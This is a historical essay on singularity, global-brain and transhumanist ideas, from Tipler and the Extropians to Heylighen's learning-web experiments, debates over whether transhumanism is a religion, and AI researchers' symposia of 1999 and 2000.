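The American physicist Frank Tipler borrowed Teilhard's name for the end point but supplied his own mechanism. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), all the life in the universe, mostly in the form of computers, becomes a mind. Tipler assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse. In his account, life will have spread everywhere by then and will steer the collapse so that it goes faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences can power computers, and the available energy grows without limit as the universe shrinks. The computers can therefore perform infinitely many operations in the finite time that remains, much as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. Tipler identified this final state with God and expected it to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

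Unlike Teilhard's law, this theory depended on something astronomers could measure. In 1998 two teams found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against the collapse the theory required.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* divided history into six epochs and called the last "The Universe Wakes Up". In his account, people first merge with their machines, and the resulting intelligence then spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute. Engineers wake the universe piece by piece, rather than it waking because it has become complex enough. "Waking" here means that matter which used to do nothing useful now processes information, so the claim is about capability on an enormous scale. It is doubtful that the result would be one mind, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, and distant parts could hardly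 share a thought unless someone found a way round the speed of light.

### The Borg and Teilhard on the Extropians' list

By the mid-1990s Teilhard had readers in the computer world. Utopia or Dystopia's *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist* (2013) describes a *Wired* article by Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg. She drew on the Internet campaigner John Perry Barlow and placed the world at "the beginning of Teilhard's third phase of evolution", in which consciousness covers the planet.

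The Extropians were less enthusiastic. In August 1997 Yudkowsky conceded on their mailing list that the idea of the singularity could make people passive, and asked how to present it better. Sandberg suggested telling people that they could influence which kind of singularity they got, and described four. A small elite with advanced nanotechnology might leave everyone else far behind. Everyone might merge into one, in a "Borg-de Chardin singularity". Many new kinds of beings might appear rapidly, as most of the major groups of animals did in the Cambrian period. Or people might ignore what was happening and not try to control it.

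The Borg are a race of cyborgs in *Star Trek* who share a single mind. Forrest Bishop, another list member, didn't recognise the second half of the name, so the next day Sandberg explained Teilhard's idea. He called it "pseudoscientific but influential" and said that Tipler's ideas came from it. Bishop thought becoming one was probably "the most boring" of the possibilities. Sandberg was not so sure, but both preferred the explosion of new beings. Unsurprisingly, a merger of all humanity had little appeal for a mostly libertarian group.

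The novelist David Brin had much the same reaction in 1998, in the discussion of Vinge's essay that Hanson organised. He noted that Teilhard's godlike combined being still had big fans, but he had never found it very appealing, at least in the standard version, where the being absorbs everyone and then thinks one thought at a time. In his novel *Earth* he had tried a variation in which people stay separate but also contribute to a new layer of planetary consciousness, and he cheerfully admitted that this was having one's cake and eating it.

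In September 1998 Finney pointed out that Vinge seemed to have started with a group mind. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a few people emerge from stasis after the crucial years and find the Earth empty. Hints from the character who lived closest to the event suggest that the cause was a technology resembling telepathy, rather than AI, and that it was binding everyone into a superintelligence. Finney didn't know whether Vinge held this view outside his fiction, although the 1993 essay does include networks among its four routes.

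Yudkowsky replied that such a slow route was great for stories but that in real life AI would come first. Technology that improves people works in a two-stage cycle, in which it improves brains and they then improve the technology, while a program that improves itself has only one stage. His own scheme for improving brains by surgery needed years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective.

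### A web that learns from its readers

Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen, at the Free University of Brussels, made the most careful attempt to turn the metaphor into a machine. They began by objecting that the World Wide Web was growing fast, but its links were only as good as the judgement of the people who made each page, and nothing corrected the bad ones. Bollen and Heylighen (1996) wrote in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* that the Web "evolves, but does not adapt".

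Brains do adapt. By a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when they are active in close succession. Bollen and Heylighen applied this to links between words. Suppose that a reader goes from "school" to "book" and then to "knowledge":

| Rule | What it strengthens | Bonus | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The link that the reader followed | 1 | school → book, book → knowledge |
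| Transitivity | A shortcut past the middle word | 0.5 | school → knowledge |
| Symmetry | The same link in the opposite direction | 0.3 | book → school, knowledge → book |

Two readers who take this path give the shortcut as much strength as one reader who chooses it directly. The frequency rule can only promote links that readers have already found. Transitivity and symmetry introduce new candidate links, which later readers choose or ignore. None of the rules weakens a link, so an unpopular one moves down the list only as others overtake it.

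For two experiments, they took the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts and gave every possible link between them a small random strength. A volunteer saw one word above the ten words most strongly linked to it, picked the one that seemed most closely associated, and then saw a new list for that word. Volunteers dissatisfied with the ten could ask for more. More than 600 people, recruited through newsgroups and mailing lists, took part in each experiment, and they made about ten choices on average before leaving. The second experiment started with new random strengths and new volunteers, and only it used the symmetry rule.

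At the start, the list under "mind" included "table", "party" and "wife". After readers had made 4,200 choices across the whole network, the list began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view", and none of the ten original random words remained. Most words had joined sensible groups after only 2,500 choices, although there were about 22,500 possible links. By the end of the second experiment, the network had nine groups, including one for time ("century", "evening", "week") and one for family and the body. The groups from the two experiments overlapped by 76%, which suggests that the random starting values did not determine the outcome. At least six of the twenty strongest links had gained strength from transitivity and symmetry before readers began to choose them.

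One weakness was that words with many incoming links attracted most of the readers, so the network learned little about the words that had few visits. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating paths back out of the crowded areas. Bollen and Heylighen judged the groups mainly by whether they looked right, and they warned that two experiments could not show that the method was stable.

Heylighen's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* describes a further test, based on a television game in which players guess a word from clues. Given "control" and "society", the network answered "government", and within its 150 words it seemed to play about as well as a person. It found answers by spreading activation. Each clue starts with some activation and passes it along its links in proportion to their strength, and the word that receives the most in total is the answer.

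These results are real, but the network learned only what its readers already knew. At every step, a person who understood the words decided which ones belonged together, and the program counted those choices.

Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, imagined applying the same methods to the whole Web. In their example, an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". The search may find nothing, but activation could spread to "animal", "touching" and "glass", and lead to a document about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. They called this a thinking web. At a higher level, "metarationality", the Web would form its own rules. For instance, it might find that most mirror-licking dogs also have a certain nervous disease, and infer that the licking is a symptom. They imagined that people would eventually connect their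 brains directly to the Web, and that thoughts would pass from one user to the Web, to another user and back.

The first obstacle was a gap in the Web's protocol. When a reader follows a link, the browser can send the new page's server the address of the page the reader came from. The transitivity rule also requires the address of the page before that, which might be on a third computer, and the protocol had no place for this information. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, first posted in 2000, Heylighen was still waiting for a common standard for servers. He noted that a company could avoid the problem by recording everyone's browsing in one huge database, but he disliked the idea because a global brain was supposed to have no centre. He also described Amazon's recommendations, which list what other buyers of a book have bought, as a simpler and more static version of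 web learning. So something close to the learning web was already in commercial use, though few of its users would have thought of it as part of a brain.

### Goertzel's web mind

In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, Goertzel compared the Internet to a very young child who can't yet tell itself from the outside world. He predicted that over the next couple of decades it would mature into a largely autonomous intelligence. At first this "global Web mind" would be separate from people, who would interact with it through their computers. Later it would draw most or all of them in.

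One of his reasons was that a purpose-built AI machine would be out of date by the time it was finished. Suppose someone sets out in 1996 to build one from 100,000 of the best available chips, and takes three years. If chips double in speed every eighteen months, the finished machine is only as powerful as 25,000 of the best chips of 1999. The Web stays up to date because its owners keep replacing the parts. Its computers together already had far more power than any single machine. But that power is of limited use if the computers can't exchange results quickly. Mayer-Kress and Barczys had timed a message to Japan and back at half a second, whereas a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour in about a thousandth of a second.

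Goertzel thought that connected computers would need the right organisation to form a mind. He compared merely connecting them to joining pieces of cortex "willy-nilly" and expecting a working brain. He believed his "psynet" model described the organisation they needed. In this model, a mind consists of small processes, which he called magicians, that constantly transform one another. Most soon disappear, but some sets survive because their members keep recreating each other. For example, A turns B into a new A, while B turns A into a new B. In an intelligent system, these lasting sets form both a hierarchical network that handles perception and control and a network of associations that serves as memory. His design for the Web, WebMind, would make each page a magician and let it look for its own links.

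He admitted that the model had not been "empirically demonstrated in any specific and definitive way", but said it was consistent with everything known about the mind from computer science, psychology, neurobiology and philosophy. The model may have fit all of this so easily because it didn't rule much out.

Goertzel later helped found a company in New York, first called Intelligenesis and then Webmind. It worked on general intelligence as well as programs for sorting documents and predicting financial markets. It closed in 2001 when it ran out of money. Shane Legg, who worked there, went on to co-found DeepMind.

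### From connections to a mind

By 2001 the idea of a planetary mind was familiar enough that *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001), an essay on Kurzweil's website, called it "neither particularly new nor particularly insightful", though worth scrutiny. That summer, according to IEET, a technology think tank, Heylighen held a workshop on the global brain in Brussels. Hibbard's paper for the workshop, *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain*, argued that minds have physical explanations, so people will eventually build conscious machines, and that these "will evolve naturally in the servers for the global Internet". The last claim does not follow, because a physical explanation of the mind would show only that some arrangement of matter produces one, not that servers will develop that arrangement.

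A brain has several things that a network of pages and users may lack:

- It acts, perceives the effects and corrects what it knows. Bollen and Heylighen could find no such loop in the Web of 1996, which stored information but pursued no goals.
- Its cells carry nearly the same genes and live or die together, so they have little reason to compete. People do compete, and some take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Heylighen concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism.
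- It has specialised regions and many types of cell, in a layout that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years.
- Its parts exchange far more information than people do. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them to treat epilepsy, the halves can respond separately in some tests. Speech carries only a few dozen bits a second.
- It keeps track of its own state. The algorithms for the learning web had no way of doing this, as the FAQ acknowledges.

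These gaps may not be permanent. A designer could add goals, feedback and self-monitoring to a network, and faster connections between people may come. But the design, rather than the number of links, would then explain the mind. In 2009, a panel of AI researchers at Asilomar rejected the idea that intelligence would spring up from the Internet by itself. Goertzel and Heylighen had already made the same point. Heylighen had accused Russell, Teilhard and others of wishful thinking for assuming that more communication would make a global brain "miraculously emerge".

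His own answer to the problem of competition was pressure to conform. In a close-knit group, the majority tends to impose its rules on anyone who cheats, and groups with more cooperative rules do better than their rivals. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's answer to people who feared becoming the Borg. According to that answer, a global brain needs variety, because it would be no cleverer than one person if everyone made the same choices. The two answers are compatible only if people can agree on how to behave while thinking differently.

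The FAQ claims much less about consciousness than Teilhard did. In its account, the global brain is not an autonomous being and would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. Heylighen compares it to a market, which combines the wishes of millions of buyers and sellers and satisfies many of them without anyone in charge. A network could solve problems as a whole in the same way, without being conscious. This defends the claim about capability well, but it gives up most of what made the idea of a planetary mind exciting.

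But Heylighen also concluded that the global brain will have emotions and, in that sense, be aware of important events. He defined a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, a definition that a thermostat comes close to meeting. His most concrete example was the public grief after Princess Diana's death in 1997. The media spread that grief around the world, but it was the millions of individual mourners who felt it, as Spencer would have expected.

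## Was the movement a religion?

Teilhard and Tipler wrote openly about God. Most people on the transhumanist mailing lists were atheists, but some of them described superintelligent machines in much the same terms. Outsiders have compared the movement to a religion since the 1990s. The movement had two of the nine marks of religion on one scholar's list, lacked four, and had the other three only on a generous reading. Some transhumanists founded religious groups, but the best-known came after the 1990s and stayed small.

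### What the participants wrote

The Extropians often called future superintelligences "Powers", a word from Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where such beings live in a region of the galaxy called the Transcend. Yudkowsky borrowed both words. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined the world "a few years before the end", when programmers would be "openly discussing how to run a Transcendence". Yudkowsky (1999) called the singularity "the true Utopia" and "the Apotheosis", Greek for turning a human being into a god, in a September 1999 message titled *Dreams of Transcendence*.

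Immortality and the end of history were also common themes. Jay Prime Positive, an Extropian whom McClellan met in Los Angeles in 1995, talked about the sort of body he wanted after he had "uploaded" his consciousness to a computer. Vinge wrote in the abstract of his 1993 talk that soon after the first superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended".

Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* had sections called "The End of History" and "The Interim Meaning of Life". The second title reflected the idea that nobody knows what life is for, but a greater intelligence might find out, so the sensible purpose in the meantime is to create one. He put this more grandly in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), writing that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

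Yudkowsky also had something like a conversion story. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message of September 1998, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought "Yes, he's right", and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He had once been sure that "the Powers will be ethical", but by the time he wrote the message he thought this dream had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires".

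Some of the fervour came from anger at suffering. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes the young Yudkowsky: "I have had it with crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age". Both preachers and secular campaigners have written this way, so the tone alone doesn't show that the movement was a religion.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

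Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Christ will take living believers up to heaven in new, immortal bodies and everyone else will stay behind to face a time of disasters. A 1999 review of Moravec's book *Robot* in Red Herring, a technology business magazine, began with Rapture novels for teenagers and the bumper sticker "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless."

The version of the joke that stuck comes from *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. Its narrator, Ellen Ngwethu, mocks the Outwarders, a faction that left ordinary humanity behind, with the words "the Rapture *for* nerds". Shalizi (1999) quoted the phrase in that form in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. By July 2007 the novelist Cory Doctorow, writing in the science fiction magazine Locus (2007), was crediting MacLeod with "the rapture *of* the nerds".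 Doctorow and Charles Stross gave a novel that title in 2012.

MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. The Los Angeles Review of Books piece *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits him with the first use. But in an online discussion that September, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross said MacLeod had told him he picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, but promised to ask again.

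The jibe is scornful, but in the novel the event it mocks has already happened. Posthuman minds are living on Jupiter, and Ngwethu wants to destroy them. Shalizi finished the book with no idea whether Ngwethu was humanity's saviour or "the biggest mass-murderer in history". Stross and Doctorow were not simply hostile either. Doctorow found parts of the idea exciting, and Stross, who called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", thought that going to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool".

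The joke's comparison to the Rapture fits the sudden change and the new bodies, but it fits the rest less well. In the Rapture, God decides who rises, and believers are safe. In Vinge's account, people build the machines, and the result may kill everyone, including those who saw it coming. Preachers of the Rapture can also describe what happens next in some detail, while Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future".

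### Rejecting religion, borrowing from it and founding it

The Extropians' official position, which More set out in *The Extropian Principles*, was that they "prefer science to mysticism, and technology to prayer", and that they wanted to understand the universe, "not to tremble before mystery". He defined faith in a better future as confidence that some external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", would solve people's problems. He argued that such faith makes people passive, so he recommended "practical optimism", which means expecting a good result because one is working for it. By his definition, some of his own readers also had faith, because they simply waited for a superintelligence to cure ageing, even if that superintelligence was a natural machine.

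Other writers used religious words for things they believed to be natural. Yudkowsky used "Apotheosis" as a metaphor for "endless growth for every human being", with no god involved. Kurzweil is harder to classify. *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (Jordan, 2006) quotes his prediction that the singularity will "infuse the world with spirit". Kurzweil explained that evolution produces ever more knowledge, beauty and love, and so moves towards what the monotheistic religions mean by God without ever reaching it. That is more than a figure of speech, although he could also laugh at himself, and the book in which he wrote this includes a picture of him as a street prophet announcing the end.

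A much smaller number founded religious bodies or wrote creeds. Jordan, who was in favour of this, listed seven "small, tentative religions" in 2006, among them the Church of Virus, the Society for Universal Immortalism and Singularitarianism itself. He noted that another, the Church of Mez, was defunct, "if it was ever intended seriously". The best-known examples are these:

| Body or creed | Started | What it teaches | Size |
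|---|---|---|---|
| Terasem, founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt | 2004 | Death is optional, and people will make God through technology | No reliable figure |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | 2006 | Technology may help to fulfil Mormon prophecies of immortality | One of the larger transhumanist groups by 2012 |
| Turing Church, founded by the physicist Giulio Prisco | 2010 | Future science may be able to resurrect the dead | A small online community |
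| Cosmism, in Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* | 2010 | Humanity should merge with its technology and spread through the universe | A book and its readers, with no church |
| Way of the Future, founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski | 2015 | People should accept and worship a godhead based on AI | A couple of thousand people, by Levandowski's account in 2023 |

Levandowski closed Way of the Future at the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023. Goertzel presented his cosmism, another of the five creeds in the table, as a practical philosophy rather than a religion. All five began after the Extropians' busiest years, so they can't show what the people on the list believed in 1996. They do show that a transhumanist could found a religion, but that few wanted to.

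Surveys give a better idea of the membership. In *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007), the sociologist James Hughes reports on more than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2004 and 2005. Sixty-two per cent called themselves secular or atheist and 24% religious or spiritual, while the rest chose neither or didn't know. Ninety-three per cent, evidently including many of the religious members, agreed that human progress would come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. The association was broader than the Extropians, so the mailing list of the 1990s may well have been even more secular.

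### The nine marks

Jordan took his list of marks from the religious scholar Gregory Alles. He wanted transhumanists to design their own religions, so he had a reason to find similarities, but he conceded that "on the face of it" transhumanism looks little like a typical religion. Applied to the mailing lists of the 1990s and early 2000s, the list comes out like this:

| Mark of religion | On the mailing lists | Verdict |
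|---|---|---|
| Belief in supernatural beings | Members expected godlike machines, but engineers would build them and physics would limit them | Disputed |
| Sacred objects, set apart from ordinary ones | None, and More wrote that "no mysteries are sacrosanct" | Not met |
| Rituals focused on sacred objects | None, though some members arranged to have themselves frozen after death | Not met |
| A moral code that the gods sanction | The Extropian Principles appeal to reason and invite revision | Not met |
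| Characteristically religious feelings | Awe, hope and a sense of calling | Met |
| Prayer or other communication with gods | None, since the Powers did not exist yet | Not met |
| A picture of the whole world and of each person's place in it | Humanity is a stage between the animals and something greater | Met |
| A life organised more or less entirely around that picture | True of Yudkowsky and perhaps a few others | Disputed |
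| A social group that all this binds together | There was a group, but argument seems to have held it together as much as belief | Disputed |

Jordan argues that future beings could count as supernatural if they had the fullest powers possible in nature. But "supernatural" normally means outside nature, and a being that needs electricity is part of nature. If great power were enough to make something a god, a Bronze Age farmer would have had to classify a nuclear submarine as one.

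Cryonics is the nearest thing transhumanism has to a ritual. It requires a community and institutions, as Jordan says, and it is distinctive of transhumanists. But he admits that it is not even a rite of passage. People pay for it, often through life insurance, because they think it may work, and would have no reason to if they were certain it wouldn't.

The movement's moral code comes closest to being religious in Yudkowsky's early writing. He said in 1999 that he wanted "to serve the ultimate good", which he had expected superintelligent beings to discover. This good would be right whether or not a machine had found it, so the machine's authority would differ from that of a god who issues commands. But if people couldn't follow the machine's reasoning, they would have to trust its answer, and in practice the difference might be hard to notice.

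How far members organised their lives around the world view is mostly guesswork. The Principles told Extropians to keep improving their bodies, minds, emotions and relationships, and even recommended meditation as a technique for "neurological augmentation", but some members probably only read the emails after work. Hughes's survey covered what transhumanists believed but gives little idea of how they spent their time.

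Jordan points out that some of the marks on the list are vague or circular, since recognising "religious feelings" requires already knowing what is religious, and that nobody has said how many marks are enough. The list also gives odd results. Devoted football supporters have sacred shirts, chants, a sacred ground, intense feelings and a close social group, and some arrange their lives around the fixtures. They arguably have more of the nine marks than the Extropians did, although they usually lack a theory of the universe.

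Jordan also considers the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's much simpler definition of religion as what connects a picture of the world with a way of life. The Extropians fit this definition well, because they thought human limits were accidents of evolution and concluded that people should try to overcome them. But Marxism and secular humanism fit it too. People who call the singularity a religion usually mean that its followers believe things without evidence, and no definition of religion can establish whether they do.

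### The critics and the replies

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes calls transhumanism a modern expression of an ancient wish to transform both society and the body. Before the Enlightenment, people could express this wish only through magical medicine, spiritual practices and religious millennialism, the belief in a coming, total and collective transformation of the world. Enlightenment thinkers then turned it into scientific and political projects. In Hughes's account, the singularitarians returned to the millennial side of the tradition. They set a date for the transformation and expected it to bring either paradise or catastrophe.

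Hughes is a leading transhumanist, so he clearly doesn't think this ancestry discredits everything that comes from it. The same millennial tradition includes Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin, who expected science to conquer disease. They hoped for too much, but they were partly right, since vaccination has wiped out smallpox.

He is harsher on the Singularity Institute. He called its plan to build a friendly superintelligence, which would protect humanity from an unfriendly one, messianic and a form of magical thinking. "Messianic" fairly describes the role the machine was to play, but "magical thinking" seems wrong, though the institute may have been far too confident that it could write such a program. A magical thinker expects a result from an act that cannot cause it, such as sticking pins in a doll, whereas writing a program is the ordinary way to make a computer do something.

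Dale Carrico, a rhetorician in California, attacked this whole style of thought, which he called "superlative" futurism, in a series of blog posts from about 2007. He argued that its writers take real prospects, such as more useful software or better medicine, and inflate them into superintelligence or an escape from death, which are versions of what theologians attribute to God. He thought the result was incoherent, because no technology can make anyone literally all-knowing or all-powerful. He also thought it came from a fear of being finite and dependent in a time of unsettling change. He believed people would do better to recognise how much they will always need one another and to argue about who benefits from actual technologies.

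More had already given part of an answer. His Principles reject "the static perfection of a utopia" and propose an "extropia" instead, an open society that keeps improving and lets people try out different ways of living. Transhumanists can expect improvement without claiming that anything will become perfect, and a machine can be far more capable than any person without knowing everything. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it is a weaker response to the point about the fear of being finite, since the Principles also call for an unlimited lifespan and for "advancing without end". More also didn't speak for everyone. A year after More published this version, Yudkowsky was hoping for "the best-of-all-possible-worlds", although the best world he could think of was one in which people kept growing.

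One of Carrico's readers replied more simply that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, to recover from illness, but only the antibiotics work. Transhumanists and Christians may both want to escape death, but that doesn't settle whether either has a method for doing so.

In March 2016 the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. About sixty people were there, most of them young, white and male. One speaker told them they had an urgent duty to help end suffering. Others talked about leaving the Earth in bodies that might no longer be human. When they described their search for an ultimate standard of the good, Singler thought it sounded somewhat like a religious discussion of God. She told them so, and they strongly denied it. She concluded that such groups still draw on religious language and ways of framing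 the future, perhaps without noticing. Her conclusion builds on the work of Robert Geraci, who studies what apocalyptic language does for AI researchers.

Sixty people in one room cannot represent a movement, and this was two decades after the main Extropian debates. If people can use a religious pattern without noticing it, their denial proves little, but then it is hard to say what would show that Singler was mistaken.

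In 2010, someone on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded, asked why the movement made people think of a doomsday cult. Yudkowsky blamed "pattern completion". He argued that outsiders notice a small group expecting the world to change completely, recognise the beginning of a familiar story, and fill in the rest from memory. For example, he said, they assume singularitarians think only believers in the singularity will be saved.

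He was mostly right about that example. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had complained that believers expected an afterlife from the singularity because they would be in a favored position when it came. But commenters in the same discussion knew of people who attributed this belief to singularitarians, and hardly anyone who held it. One had met a single person who came close, and who thought that only those who had helped to build the technology would deserve to benefit. Another commenter pointed out that if somebody prevents an asteroid strike, people who did nothing to help survive just as well as everyone else. A friendly superintelligence would likewise benefit people who had done nothing to bring it about, unlike a religion that saves only its believers.

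But in the same year a LessWrong member called Roko supplied a missing part of the pattern, arguing that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, perhaps by simulating them and tormenting the copies. Readers quickly noticed the similarity to hell and to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and belief requires little sacrifice. Singler, who discusses the episode at length, reports that some members compared it to what they had heard at Sunday school.

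Yudkowsky said that the post had caused some readers real psychological harm. He hoped that its argument was false, and he banned discussion of it. A church would not normally hope that its own doctrine of damnation was false or ban discussion of it, although the ban looked like a taboo to outsiders. So pattern completion explains some of what critics thought they saw, but not all of it, because members had written about the "Apotheosis" and the machine that punishes the unhelpful.

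### Likeness and truth

Stross was blunter in *dude you broke the future* (2018), the text of a talk, where he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and added that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He said its followers are mostly vehement atheists but can't escape the history of the civilisation that formed them. Jordan, by contrast, had thought that transhumanists and Christians arrived at similar ideas separately, because they share the same human hopes. Both men are probably right about some cases. The idea of a final, all-embracing mind passed from Teilhard to Tipler and on to the Extropians' list, but people can wish not to die without getting the idea from anyone else.

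Neither explanation shows whether a superintelligence is possible. Stross addresses that question more directly when he remarks that the story of the singularity seems to rely on "... and then a miracle happens" in several places. A missing step is a serious fault in any argument, and Good's case for an intelligence explosion has one. The fault would be just as serious if he had written in a drier style, and a reader can find it without knowing anything about Christianity.

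The comparison with religion does give a reason to be cautious about believers' confidence. The participants in Doctorow and colleagues' discussion found a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, chose 2045, when he would be 97. Preachers have been predicting the end of the world for two thousand years, and they have been wrong every time. If the same wishes drive both kinds of prediction, the believers' sincerity and the exactness of their dates should count for very little. The claim may still have a lot of other support, or none.

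Jordan's own example was spaceflight. For thousands of years people told stories about gods in the sky and mortals who visited them, but no one could go there. In the nineteenth century Nikolai Fyodorov, a devout Russian librarian, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, and saw that they would need other planets to live on. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied as a teenager in the Moscow library where Fyodorov worked, and came to share some of his hopes. In 1903 he published the equation that relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. Fyodorov's faith may help explain why Tsiolkovsky cared about leaving the Earth, but engineers tested the equation by launching rockets.

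## How did AI researchers respond?

For decades after Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines, few AI researchers discussed it. From 1999 they debated such ideas at symposia and in magazines, and in 2009 a panel of leading researchers wanted the public to know that they thought the radical outcomes were very unlikely. A minority of researchers took the subject seriously all along. In a later poll of the field by other researchers, the median estimate of the chance of a rapid jump to superintelligence was 10%.

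### Near-silence, with exceptions

Good's paper was "largely unappreciated at the time", according to Chalmers. Most of the later discussion took place on Internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers's own experience shows how poorly the idea circulated. He recalls in a later article that, as a graduate student in an AI laboratory at Indiana University in the early 1990s, he thought he had come up with the idea of an intelligence explosion himself, though he now suspects he had absorbed it from others. In 1996 he argued for it on Australian television in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat. He first came across the word "singularity" in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website. AI researchers' silence is therefore poor evidence of what they thought of the idea, because those who had never heard of it had not rejected it.

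Some of the exceptions came from the centre of the field. Solomonoff had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In his 1985 article, the source of the speed explosion idea, he also considered what Chalmers calls a "population explosion", rapid growth in the number of artificial AI researchers. People can copy a program much faster than they can train a scientist, so research could speed up even if no single program became faster or cleverer.

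Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organisers, once called the brain a "meat machine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* He wrote an afterword for Vinge's *True Names*. In a 1994 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children.

Moravec did the most to quantify the subject. His book *Mind Children* (1988) described machines that would succeed humanity. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better hardware, and he estimated how much computing power would match the brain. A computer needed about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would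 take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as much for its size as the retina does.

### Hofstadter's two symposia

Books published by Moravec and Kurzweil around the beginning of 1999 made the subject harder to ignore. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and ran the laboratory where Chalmers had studied, thought universities should examine it in public.

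The first symposium, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", took place at Indiana University on 6 March 1999. The announcement appears in *12.0431 millennarian dooms* (Kambouris, Meister and Witmer, 1999), an issue of an email digest for humanities scholars. The organisers asked whether the books were "the sublimest of hokum" or something to take seriously. They also asked why, if the books were hokum, leading publishers printed them and major newspapers reviewed them.

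More than 300 people came. Only three of the nine panellists held posts in computer science, so the event is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. The other six included the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who had coined the term "boundary-work" for how scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science. Rob Kling, whom the Los Angeles Times credits with organising the event, complained that the books ignored economics. He asked whether superintelligent machines "grow", "spring up" or "are built by companies", and pointed out that industry wanted machines for narrow tasks. This was true in 1999, but it concerned demand for superintelligent machines rather than whether they could be built.

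Hofstadter's second symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", took place at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors. The announcement, which the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded to colleagues (Engelbart, 2000, in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*), described Kurzweil's and Moravec's books as "not the works of crackpots", though it called their scenarios "surrealistic". One visitor, writing in the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), estimated the overflowing crowd at 700 to 800.

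The speakers took these positions, according to notes by Craig Kaplan in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000) and a summary for the website Slashdot by csy, in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*:

| Speaker | Known for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventions and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | By 2050, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as all human brains together |
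| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Machines will overtake people this century, and nobody can stop the technology |
| Bill Joy | Co-founding Sun Microsystems | People should give up the most dangerous technologies, including some robotics |
| John Holland | Inventing genetic algorithms | Machine intelligence will come eventually, but not by 2100 |
| John Koza | Inventing genetic programming | Evolved programs can rival people at some tasks, but a mind needs far more computing power |
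| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology | Stopping research would leave the technology to people with bad intentions |
| Kevin Kelly | Editing *Wired* | Many kinds of intelligence will exist, and none will replace humanity |
| Frank Drake | The search for extraterrestrial life | Spoke mainly about that search |

Holland gave the most sceptical talk. He said that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law" and took the board game Go as an example. Each of the 361 points on a standard board is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements. One more row and column would add 39 points and multiply that number by 3<sup>39</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. To examine every arrangement on the larger board in the same time, a computer would need 62 doublings of speed, which would take 93 years at eighteen months each. Holland was right that faster hardware cannot easily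 make up for a poor method, but methods can improve too. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players after learning which moves were worth examining.

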